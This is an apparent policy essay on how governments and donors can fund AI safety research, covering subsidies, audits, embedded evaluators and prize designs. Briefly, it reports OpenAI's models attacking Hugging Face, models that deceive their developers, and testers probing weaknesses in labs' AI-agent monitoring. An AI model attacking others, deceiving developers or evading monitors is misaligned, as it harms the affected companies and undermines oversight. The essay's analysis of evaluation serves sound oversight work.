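Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, preferably through one insurer that the developers own together. That insurer would pay the claims of all five labs, so it would gain $30 million from the $10 million project and have good reason to fund it. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects plants. Their shared insurer requires membership in the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums.

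But Trout concedes that insurers won't fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' current products. Trout also cites critics of regulation by insurance, who have found insurers underpricing risk to win business and encouraging customers to tick boxes.

If officials enforce a rule that requires safety work, subsidizing the same work adds nothing. Rewards for model filings have this problem. Similarly, in Tsoy's model, once a minimum standard forces firms above their own safety target, a small subsidy only changes who pays, though it may keep some firms from giving up on AI. Jensen and colleagues describe another race model, by Han and others, in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

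Liability and rules seem better than subsidies for making a company's own product safe. But neither they nor insurers would generate much funding for exploratory research, so there is still a case for spending public money on it.

### Safety work that also sells

Much safety work makes a model more useful, and companies already do a lot of it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these papers, 39% were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24% were about understanding a model's inner workings.

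Delaney and colleagues then considered whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. They found three kinds with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

- building small models that deceive or misbehave, so that researchers can test safety methods on them;
- preventing harm from interactions between AI systems;
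- designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave.

Together these made up three of the 80 papers. The count is more than two years old and excludes research that companies did not publish, but it shows a funder roughly where $S_0$ is low.

The argument against paying for dual-use work is that firms will probably do it anyway, just as scores on some safety benchmarks rise with general ability even without a subsidy. A subsidy might only bring the improvement forward, and a more saleable model also brings in money for the next stage of the race. Ren and colleagues want the correlation with capabilities reported for every new safety test, and a funder could ask applicants for that figure.

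The UK government makes a commercial case for funding alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It argues that distrust is holding back AI adoption, and that solving alignment would remove this barrier and keep Britain competitive. But if customers want AI they can trust, companies have a reason to pay for this research themselves.

Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may keep a useful method secret, so a grant can buy publication even where it doesn't buy extra research. Smaller developers could then use the method too. Dual-use work is also less likely to backfire when only safe products sell well, as with self-driving cars. In Jensen and colleagues' model, $\theta$ is then low or negative, and cheaper computing improves safety.

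Companies have strong reasons to develop safety evaluations, but also a reason to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore favour public support for independent evaluations, regardless of how much companies spend on their own evaluations. A funder could apply a similar test to all dual-use work and pay only when it gets publication or independence that the company would not have provided.

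### Who is likeliest to add work

Leading laboratories are the least promising recipients. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A grant of £1 million would be about a thousandth of one percent of that. Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing costs, but it can still afford any safety project it wants. If it neglects one, it probably prefers to use its researchers elsewhere, and a small grant won't change that. OpenAI has put money into Britain's public alignment fund, and in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it described its support as a complement to its internal work.

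Subsidies are more likely to add safety work at small evaluators, which test other companies' models. In the Spanish data, firms with fewer than 50 staff kept adding their own money until the subsidy covered 36–41% of their research, compared with 17–25% for firms with 250 to 499 staff. Those firms were manufacturers, so the figures are only a rough guide to evaluators. An evaluator that depends on fees from labs also has a reason to go easy on them, and public money could make it more independent. The risk is that the evaluator drops tests a lab would have paid for, so that public money only replaces the lab's.

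Universities propose more research than they have the money to do. The UK AI Security Institute runs the fund that OpenAI joined, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. An earlier British programme offered grants of up to £200,000 and chose 20 projects from over 300 applications by universities, businesses and non-profits, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

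Those success rates of about 7% suggest that many people want to do safety work but lack the money. Some winners might still have done the work without a grant, either because they had another funder or because they had rewritten an existing project to fit. Checking how many rejected applicants did the work anyway would give a fair idea of what the winners might have done otherwise. A professor who drops another subject to take a safety grant adds safety work but reduces work on the other subject.

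Subsidies probably add the most safety work per pound when they go to independent researchers, who can do little without a salary or a laboratory. The evidence for this is thin and consists largely of accounts like Corvino's of how poorly funded such researchers are in China. Funders also have less information for judging someone with no institution and a short record, so more of the added work may be poor.

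## Who checks the work and what a false claim costs

A funder who backs small groups with short track records will sometimes receive claims for work that nobody did. Chinese bus makers claimed subsidies for vehicles they had never finished, and a test report is easier to fake. How often applicants cheat depends on how much they save by it, how likely the funder is to find out, and how the funder responds.

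### The deterrence rule

Suppose a safety subsidy pays $B$ for a finished piece of work. Honest work costs the applicant $c$, and faking it costs $f$. The funder audits each claim with probability $p$, and for now an audit always exposes a fake. An exposed cheat repays $B$ and pays a fine $F$. An honest applicant ends up with $B - c$, and a cheat ends up, on average, with $B - f - p(B + F)$. Cheating therefore pays when

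$$c - f > p(B + F).$$

The left side is what the cheat saves by not doing the work, and the right side is the penalty it can expect. (The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in much this way in 1968.)

Suppose a funder pays 1 million for work that costs 600,000 to do honestly and 100,000 to fake, so a cheat saves 500,000. If the only penalty is repayment, the funder has to audit half of all claims to make honest work the better choice. Adding a fine of four times the payment reduces the share it has to audit to 10%. The table also includes two penalties between these extremes. Suzhou King Long paid a fine of about half of what it had to return, and the American False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss.

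| Penalty for an exposed cheat | Audit rate if audits catch every fake | Audit rate if audits catch half | Audit rate for an applicant who can't do the work, if audits catch every fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment only | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Repayment plus half the payment | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Repayment plus twice the payment | 17% | 33% | 30% |
| Repayment plus four times the payment | 10% | 20% | 18% |

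The rule assumes an applicant who could do the work honestly and make a profit of 400,000. Some applicants can't do the work at all, and the last column covers them. Their only alternative to cheating is not applying, so they gain 900,000 by faking the work, and deterring them takes far more auditing.

A repayment clause alone is a weak deterrent, because a firm caught cheating only returns money it was never owed. Slow checks weaken it further. In 2025, China's industry ministry was still rejecting vehicle subsidy claims from 2016 to 2020, and a firm that repays after five years without interest has had a free loan. At an interest rate of 5%, repaying 1 million five years later costs about 784,000 in today's money, which raises the audit rate needed to deter cheating from 50% to 64%. The clause should therefore at least charge interest.

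A fine deters a lab only up to the amount the lab can pay, which limits how far a funder can use large fines to keep audits rare. A lab with 1.5 million, including the subsidy, can't pay a fine of 5 million, so the funder has to audit a third of such a lab's claims however large the fine in the contract is. A ban from future funding works better on small groups. If a lab expects to clear 400,000 a year from honest grants, a three-year ban costs it 1.2 million, nobody has to collect the money, and the required audit rate falls to 23%. China added a ban of this length to its penalties in 2006, and measured misuse of research grants then fell, though firms were also relabelling more by that time. The ban would have to apply to the people who made the claim, or they could register a new company to avoid it.

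Employees are the cheapest way to detect false claims. An engineer knows whether the tests ran, and the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers.

### Why audits of safety research miss so much

If audits catch only a share $d$ of the fakes, the right side of the rule becomes $pd(B+F)$. At $d = 0.5$, every audit rate doubles, as the table shows. If repayment is the only penalty, the funder would then have to audit every claim, and at any lower $d$ even that would not be enough.

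Suppose a lab takes a subsidy to test whether a model will help with cyberattacks, and reports that all 1,000 attempts to get help failed. The auditor finds 1,000 genuine records. They could come from a safe model and determined testers, or from testers who asked weak questions because they wanted a clean result. To tell the difference, the auditor has to repeat the tests with better attackers on the same version of the model, and the lab may have withdrawn that version. Even if the repeat contradicts the lab's result, that doesn't prove the lab lied, since honest research results often fail to hold up. If an AI system ran the tests badly, the lab itself may not know that the result is unreliable.

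Detection is therefore worst for the most important claims, those about how dangerous a system is. The deterrence rule works only against fraud, not against gaming that the rules allow.

A funder can raise $d$ by insisting on claims that could turn out to be false. "We assessed cyber risk" commits the lab to almost nothing, but an auditor can test the claim "We put these 1,000 prompts to this version of the model between these dates and kept every answer." If the lab invented a tenth of the answers, an auditor who picks 50 at random has a better than 99% chance of including at least one invented answer. To recognise it, the auditor needs a stored copy of the model and its settings, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. This check would establish that the work took place, but an expert would still have to judge its quality.

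### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An auditor can also see a violation and keep quiet. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants, 233 of which they assigned at random to a new system. It worked like this:

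1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so an auditor could no longer win business by being lenient.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the readings soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeated readings showed that 59% did. The auditors placed many readings just below the legal limit, much as Chinese firms reported research spending just above a threshold. If every violation they reported was real, they disclosed about one in eight violations. At that detection rate, even the fine of four times the payment would require audits of roughly 84% of claims.

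Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the plants typically differ), and the worst polluters cut it most. The pollution limits were the same as before, but the regulator now received more honest reports.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeated readings. Its results were also easier to check than claims about AI safety, because anyone with a probe can measure the dust in a chimney again the next day, and few people dispute what the reading means.

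### When the official is the weak point

The calculation so far assumes that the official always acts on what an audit finds. If the official acts only with probability $q$, the expected penalty shrinks to $pdq(B+F)$. In the example, a funder that audits 20% of claims, catches half the fakes it audits and charges five times the payment in total has just enough deterrence if officials always act. If they let off half of the exposed cheats, the audit rate has to rise to 40%.

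A separate experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), shows how much $q$ matters. The regulator inspected a random group of plants more often. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits. But the regulator was no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them, because it mostly reserved those for extreme polluters, which its own inspectors were already good at finding. The plants complied only slightly more and their average pollution did not fall significantly, even though a count of inspections would have made the regulator look twice as strict.

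Officials can also sell their decisions. In *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation*, Fang, Lerner and colleagues (2018) studied Chinese firms at a time when subsidies covered about a quarter of firms' research spending. They measured how strongly subsidies were predicted by merit and by spending on entertainment and travel, a common cover for bribes in China. They judged merit by how much innovation a firm had produced from its past research spending. They then compared the strength of each predictor before and after the national anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012, and before and after the departure of the local officials who ran innovation programmes.

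After both the campaign and officials' departures, subsidies followed past innovation more closely, depended less on the suspicious spending, and became significantly and positively associated with later innovation. The campaign reached the whole country at once, so other changes around 2012 might explain part of the result. But officials left at different times in different places, and subsidies changed in the same direction after those departures.

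The evidence that officials chose better firms is stronger than the evidence that the money then did more to increase innovation. Better firms would innovate more even if the money added nothing, which is the additionality problem again. Patents are also a doubtful sign of innovation in this period because they helped firms get tax cuts.

Bribery also weakens the case for large fines. A cheat who is caught and faces a fine of 5 million will pay up to 5 million for an official's silence, so a bigger fine makes that silence more valuable. Repeated checks by a separate body are a better safeguard, because the cheat would have to bribe two offices without knowing which claims the second will check. Those checks also help in countries with little bribery, where the more likely problem is a programme manager who launched the scheme, announced its numbers and doesn't want to find out that a fifth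 of them are false.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. They do this voluntarily, not as a condition of a subsidy, but the terms of access show what checking a laboratory involves.

Evaluators used to see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also points out that a model can do damage inside a company long before its public release.

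The terms once heavily favoured the companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's own report, so they could check its reasoning but not its facts.

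In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and limited redactions to categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table compares three of these arrangements.

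| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | Redactions in preset categories, no veto | Redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no published results on models OpenAI keeps in-house |
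| Evaluator's right to complain | May say whether a redaction was justified | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions | May say what access it asked for and OpenAI refused |

Apollo also can't publish anything it learns only from talking to OpenAI staff until OpenAI formally confirms it, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access.

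Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but considers it a retreat from the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model acting against its users.

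Money is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat. Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and equipment. But the companies still choose which evaluators get access, and evaluators can't work without it, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies even when they aren't paid.

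Some evaluators are businesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR, a charity, does. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation yet.

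Deeper access seems to change reviewers' conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

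In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment, which began in August. The preset redaction categories it announced in October are narrower. METR was free to tell readers about the redactions, so they know that evidence was withheld.

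A British parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Unlike the auditors' readings in Gujarat, which somebody repeated, METR's work has to be taken on trust. METR's finding hardly helped Anthropic, which is some reassurance about METR's honesty, but an honest evaluator can still make a mistake that nobody outside can find.

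A government that pays for safety work could assign the evaluator instead of letting the lab choose, pay the evaluator from a central pool, and have a second group repeat a sample of the checks. It could fund the pool by holding back a small part of each grant.

### Objections to heavier checking

Checking has a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small group's budget. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a little over half a person-year. If we guess that a person-year costs £200,000 with overheads, the assessment cost about £106,000, just over half of a £200,000 grant.

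Paying for checks from a central pool takes most of that burden off the recipient. Britain's alignment fund gave about £27 million to 60 projects. Holding back 5% would raise £1.35 million, which would pay for about 13 assessments of that size, enough to check a fifth of the projects. That is also the rate the example requires when audits catch half of all fakes and the fine is four times the payment. Checks on a university project should cost much less than an assessment of a whole company, so the same money would probably pay for more of them. The recipient still loses time to interviews and record-keeping, which is a real loss for a team of three. A funder could exempt the smallest grants from everything except keeping logs, but it would need to add up all the grants to the same people, or applicants would split their projects to stay under the limit.

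There may also be too few people competent to judge safety research. The same names recur on the companies' lists, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so both could miss the problems METR misses. Some of these groups might also apply for the subsidies they would be checking. But an ordinary auditor can confirm that logs exist, that the named people did the work and that the code runs, which leaves the experts free for the questions that need them. A few experts with access can also find a lot. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses, and that a pair of researchers did the same at OpenAI with similar results. They were looking for software flaws that the companies wanted found, though, and a lab that had faked a result would be less helpful.

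Penalties may also frighten off honest researchers whose work is risky. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns honest work with probability $e$. Honesty now pays only if

$$p(d - e)(B + F) \geq c - f,$$

since auditors who condemn everybody deter nobody. If the funder audits just enough to satisfy this, an honest applicant can expect to lose

$$\frac{e}{d-e}\,(c - f).$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $e = 0.1$, an honest lab expects to lose 125,000 of the 400,000 it would have earned. When $e$ passes about 22%, the expected loss exceeds the whole 400,000 and honest labs stop applying. Because the fine does not appear in the expression, a funder that raises fines and cuts audits leaves the average burden on honest applicants unchanged but concentrates it on fewer of them. This is worse for a small lab that one wrong verdict could close.

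Funders can lower $e$ by punishing lies but not disappointing results. A repayment clause that covers any result that "does not hold" would make researchers liable for honest findings that later work overturns, and sensible people would then propose only projects that were likely to succeed. If the clause covers only invented data, tests that never ran and money spent elsewhere, a researcher who tried something difficult and failed owes nothing. The funder and researcher can also agree on a plan beforehand, so that an auditor compares the records with the plan and ignores whether the idea worked. This protects bold research, but lazy research that follows its plan would also pass the audit.

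Secrecy is the hardest of these problems. Details of how a lab trains its models would help competitors and attackers, so companies have real reasons to withhold them. Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole an access key for public models from METR and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators could give their full reports to a body that can keep secrets. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee oversees OpenAI from inside the same organisation. A public body such as the AI Security Institute would be more independent.

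Checking is easier when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make it work. METR tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, according to its report *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A funder could favour work on such models because any competent outsider can repeat the tests.

A funder could refuse to pay for work on secret models unless its own auditors see everything. But the largest labs could turn the money down, so the condition would mostly bind universities and small evaluators, which have fewer secrets.

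## Ways to pay: grants, staged payments, prizes and purchase commitments

Auditors can check only what the terms of an award allow them to check, and those terms depend on the form of payment. A funder that gives a grant pays for salaries and equipment whether or not the idea works, while a funder that offers a prize pays only the winner and every entrant covers its own costs. The table compares seven forms of payment.

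| Form | What triggers the money | Who bears the cost of failure | What the funder must specify first | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed grant | Experts approve a proposal | Funder | The field and the criteria | Propose work already under way |
| Staged grant | Experts approve a proposal, then its early results | Funder, mostly for the small early stage | What counts as progress | Collect early-stage grants for a living |
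| Payment on replication | Another team gets the same result | Researcher | The claim and how to repeat it | Claim something obvious |
| Prize | An entry wins a test | Every entrant | The test and the deadline | Build for the test |
| Purchase commitment | Users buy a product that meets a specification | Developer | The product, price and quantity | Lobby over the specification |
| Delayed award | Judges decide years later that the work proved useful | Researcher | Who will judge, and when | Campaign for the credit |
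| Computing credit | The recipient uses computer time | Whoever provides the computers | Which uses qualify | Run other work on the machines |

Paying only for success protects the taxpayer but puts off people who can't wait for the money. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for a £1 million prize. Each has a 10% chance of winning, so none should spend more than £100,000, and nine will get nothing back. A company can spread that loss over its other projects, but a university group with two salaries to pay every month can't.

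Delayed awards, such as the Nobel Prizes, make researchers wait longer to be paid. If a project costs £200,000, has a one-in-five chance of an award five years later, and the researcher borrows at 10%, the award has to be about £1.6 million for the project to break even on average. Few independent researchers could borrow on those terms. The advantage is that judges can see what happened after the work was done, such as whether other labs still use a method five years later, which nobody could have learned from the proposal.

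Paying when a finding is replicated shortens the wait. Suppose a funder pays £100,000 for any finding that passes a statistical test, and worthless ideas pass 5% of the time. A team that tests twenty worthless ideas can expect one payment. If the funder pays only when an independent team repeats the result, the expected total falls to £5,000. If the test detects real effects 80% of the time, honest teams will also go unpaid for one real finding in five, because the repeat will fail. Teams will also prefer claims that are sure to replicate, such as that a chatbot refuses a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, even if they teach us nothing new.

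### A promise to buy vaccines

The best-documented purchase commitment concerns the pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy a vaccine against it for poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the terms and the results. (All three belonged to the expert group that helped design the scheme.)

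The pledge addressed a problem that economists call hold-up. A vaccine company spends its research money before it negotiates a price. By then it can't get the money back, so governments can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose. A company that foresees this may skip the research or build too small a factory. A binding promise made beforehand gives it a reason to invest.

A fixed subsidy on each dose would not have been enough. A sole supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, because a bigger factory would only bring in the same money sooner. The donors therefore tied the money to promised supply:

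1. A company promised to supply $X$ million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
2. In return it secured a share of $X/200$ of the $1.5 billion, since forecasts put the need at 200 million doses a year.
3. It received that share as an extra payment on each of the first doses it sold.
4. Countries that wanted the vaccine paid part of the price themselves.

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which secured each company 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Selling those doses at $3.50 each could bring each company another $1.05 billion over the ten years, so the fund supplied less than a fifth of its potential revenue from the deal.

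By 2018 nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the full course of the vaccine, and Kremer and colleagues estimate that it had saved 700,000 lives. It was cheap, at about $83 for each year of healthy life gained. But companies were already running late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, so some of this would have happened anyway.

To estimate what the pledge added, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international buyer supported over a similar period without a purchase commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised. Because the comparison covers only two vaccines, any other difference between them could explain part of the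 gap. Still, the pneumococcal vaccine was such good value that the pledge would have been worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding up vaccination.

The donors had to specify what the vaccine must do, the number of doses, the highest price and the eligible countries. Clinical trials could show whether a vaccine met the standard, and the countries' own payments showed whether there was demand. A safety tool for AI would need different terms. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so production capacity doesn't matter, but a tool for testing models goes out of date as models change. An AI funder should therefore tie its money to upkeep, much as the vaccine donors tied theirs to supply. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds, in a formal model, that the best terms depend heavily on how close the product is to completion.

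The donors may have overpaid, since both companies carried on when the price fell to $2.90. But Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, because going without a vaccine does far more harm than overpaying for one. An AI safety funder can't easily use this argument, because it doesn't know what a safety tool is worth.

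### Small grants before large ones

The American Small Business Innovation Research programme gives grants in two phases. In Phase 1, a firm gets about $150,000 to try out an idea over nine months. Firms that can show progress may then apply for about $1 million in Phase 2. Eleven federal agencies take part.

Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, obtained the Department of Energy's confidential rankings of grant applicants. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many a separate office would fund. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser were therefore probably much alike, so any later difference between them can be attributed to the grant.

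The grants worked well for firms just starting out. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) used records of 7,436 firms and found that a Phase 1 grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The published article, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reports that the grant roughly doubled the chance of getting venture capital.

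Phase 2 achieved about a tenth as much per dollar as Phase 1. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, measured patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Phase 1 raised this figure by about 250% from an average of 12, adding about 30 for $150,000. Phase 2 doubled it from an average of 20, adding 20 for $1 million. The Phase 2 estimate is less reliable because there were too few applicants to use the rankings. The winners were probably better firms to begin with, which would make Phase 2 look more effective than it was.

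One reason for the difference is that many of the best firms left. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital, as Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Phase 2 barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors, which kept out some successful firms.

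The department paid Phase 1 grants as a lump sum and did not monitor how firms spent them. Firms still had a reason to spend the money well, because they needed it to show that their technology worked and had to show progress to get more. The grants helped young firms most, raising the chance of venture capital by 13.6 percentage points for firms under ten years old, compared with 4.7 points for older ones.

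Three outside experts reviewed each application, and officials ranked the firms partly on those reviews. Once Howell accounted for which firms had won, a firm's rank did not predict its later success. The experts may have been good at rejecting hopeless proposals, but they could not usefully rank the reasonable ones.

Staged grants also attract firms that make a business of winning them, which critics call "SBIR mills" after the programme's initials. Seven companies in Howell's data applied more than 50 times each. A grant's effect on patents fell by 20% with each award the firm had already won, so if the decline compounds, a fourth grant had about half the effect of the first. Congress renewed the programme in April 2026 after a six-month lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). From the 2027 fiscal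 year, agencies will limit how many proposals businesses can submit, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*.

The public benefit beyond the firms is less clear. Howell's 2014 draft found little sign that grants produced patents that others built on. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* reports that each patent from the department's grant recipients led to about three more by other firms and inventors.

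Specifying too much can also waste money. The US Air Force used to invite proposals on narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and three colleagues found that winning an open competition raised the chance that the military adopted the technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. Open competitions worked better even among firms that applied to both kinds. The Air Force could describe what it wanted precisely, but it did not know which technologies were worth requesting.

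### Prizes

In a 2012 article, Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the yearly competitions for farm machinery and other inventions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Prizes attracted more entries and were associated with better patents in the same fields, and medals had a larger effect than money. The link with patents was clearest when the society rotated its categories on a fixed schedule, so it wasn't just rewarding fields that were already booming. The judges could try the machines and compare them, which is much harder to do with a theory of how AI systems form goals.

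A prize can have a reliable test and still buy something of little use. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It held back about 2.8 million ratings for testing. Entrants could see their scores on half of them, but the secret other half decided the winner, so nobody could win by tuning an entry to the visible scores. One team won in 2009 with a 10.06% improvement. Netflix adopted some methods from an earlier stage of the contest but never put the full winning system into service, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

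### What Britain and the United States fund now

Britain's Alignment Project, which funded the 60 alignment projects discussed earlier, is a peer-reviewed grant programme. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. The timetable gave reviewers a week to sort more than 800 initial applications. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 101 shortlisted teams then worked with its staff to improve their plans, which expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed.

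The institute pays teams monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. At the end it checks whether each team delivered what it had agreed to. It would be unfair to require proof that a pure mathematics project had made AI safer, but the arrangement has two weak points. Applicants help to plan their own milestones, so they can choose easy ones. Also, each funder in the coalition, which includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, may score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total.

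Who pays can change what researchers do with their findings. Howell and four colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities after cuts in federal funding, when many turned to private funders. The researchers published less. They were about half as likely to start a high-tech company and twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents, partly because private funders tend to claim the results. The same could happen in safety research, where much of the public benefit comes from letting everyone use the findings.

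The AI Security Institute has closed applications to *The Alignment Project* and does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the institute's *Grants*, recipients report against financial and non-financial measures, and proposals should offer research that would not happen without the money, though any applicant can claim this.

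Britain's October 2026 package is much larger. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security programmes worth £415 million:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab;
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
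- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, including a £25 million challenge fund for British companies.

Each item has a sum and a purpose but no stated test of success. The infrastructure centre will be the easiest to judge, because someone can check whether a repair has removed a weakness. That is a better measure than the number of weaknesses found. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also lists a £15 million AI challenge prize in the wider package.

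Credits make up much of the headline figure for the Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a total of up to £300 million, of which only £100 million is public money. The rest is computing, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia has also pledged $250 million of computing to British safety research over five years, through cloud companies that run its chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reported in mid-October that nothing was under contract and that the suppliers and commercial terms were undecided. The $250 million is Nvidia's own valuation, and the computing might be worth less to a researcher. A team given £100,000 in cash might spend £30,000 on computing and the rest on salaries. If it got £100,000 of credits instead, it would probably run experiments that it considered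 hardly worth doing, and it couldn't use the credits to pay its staff.

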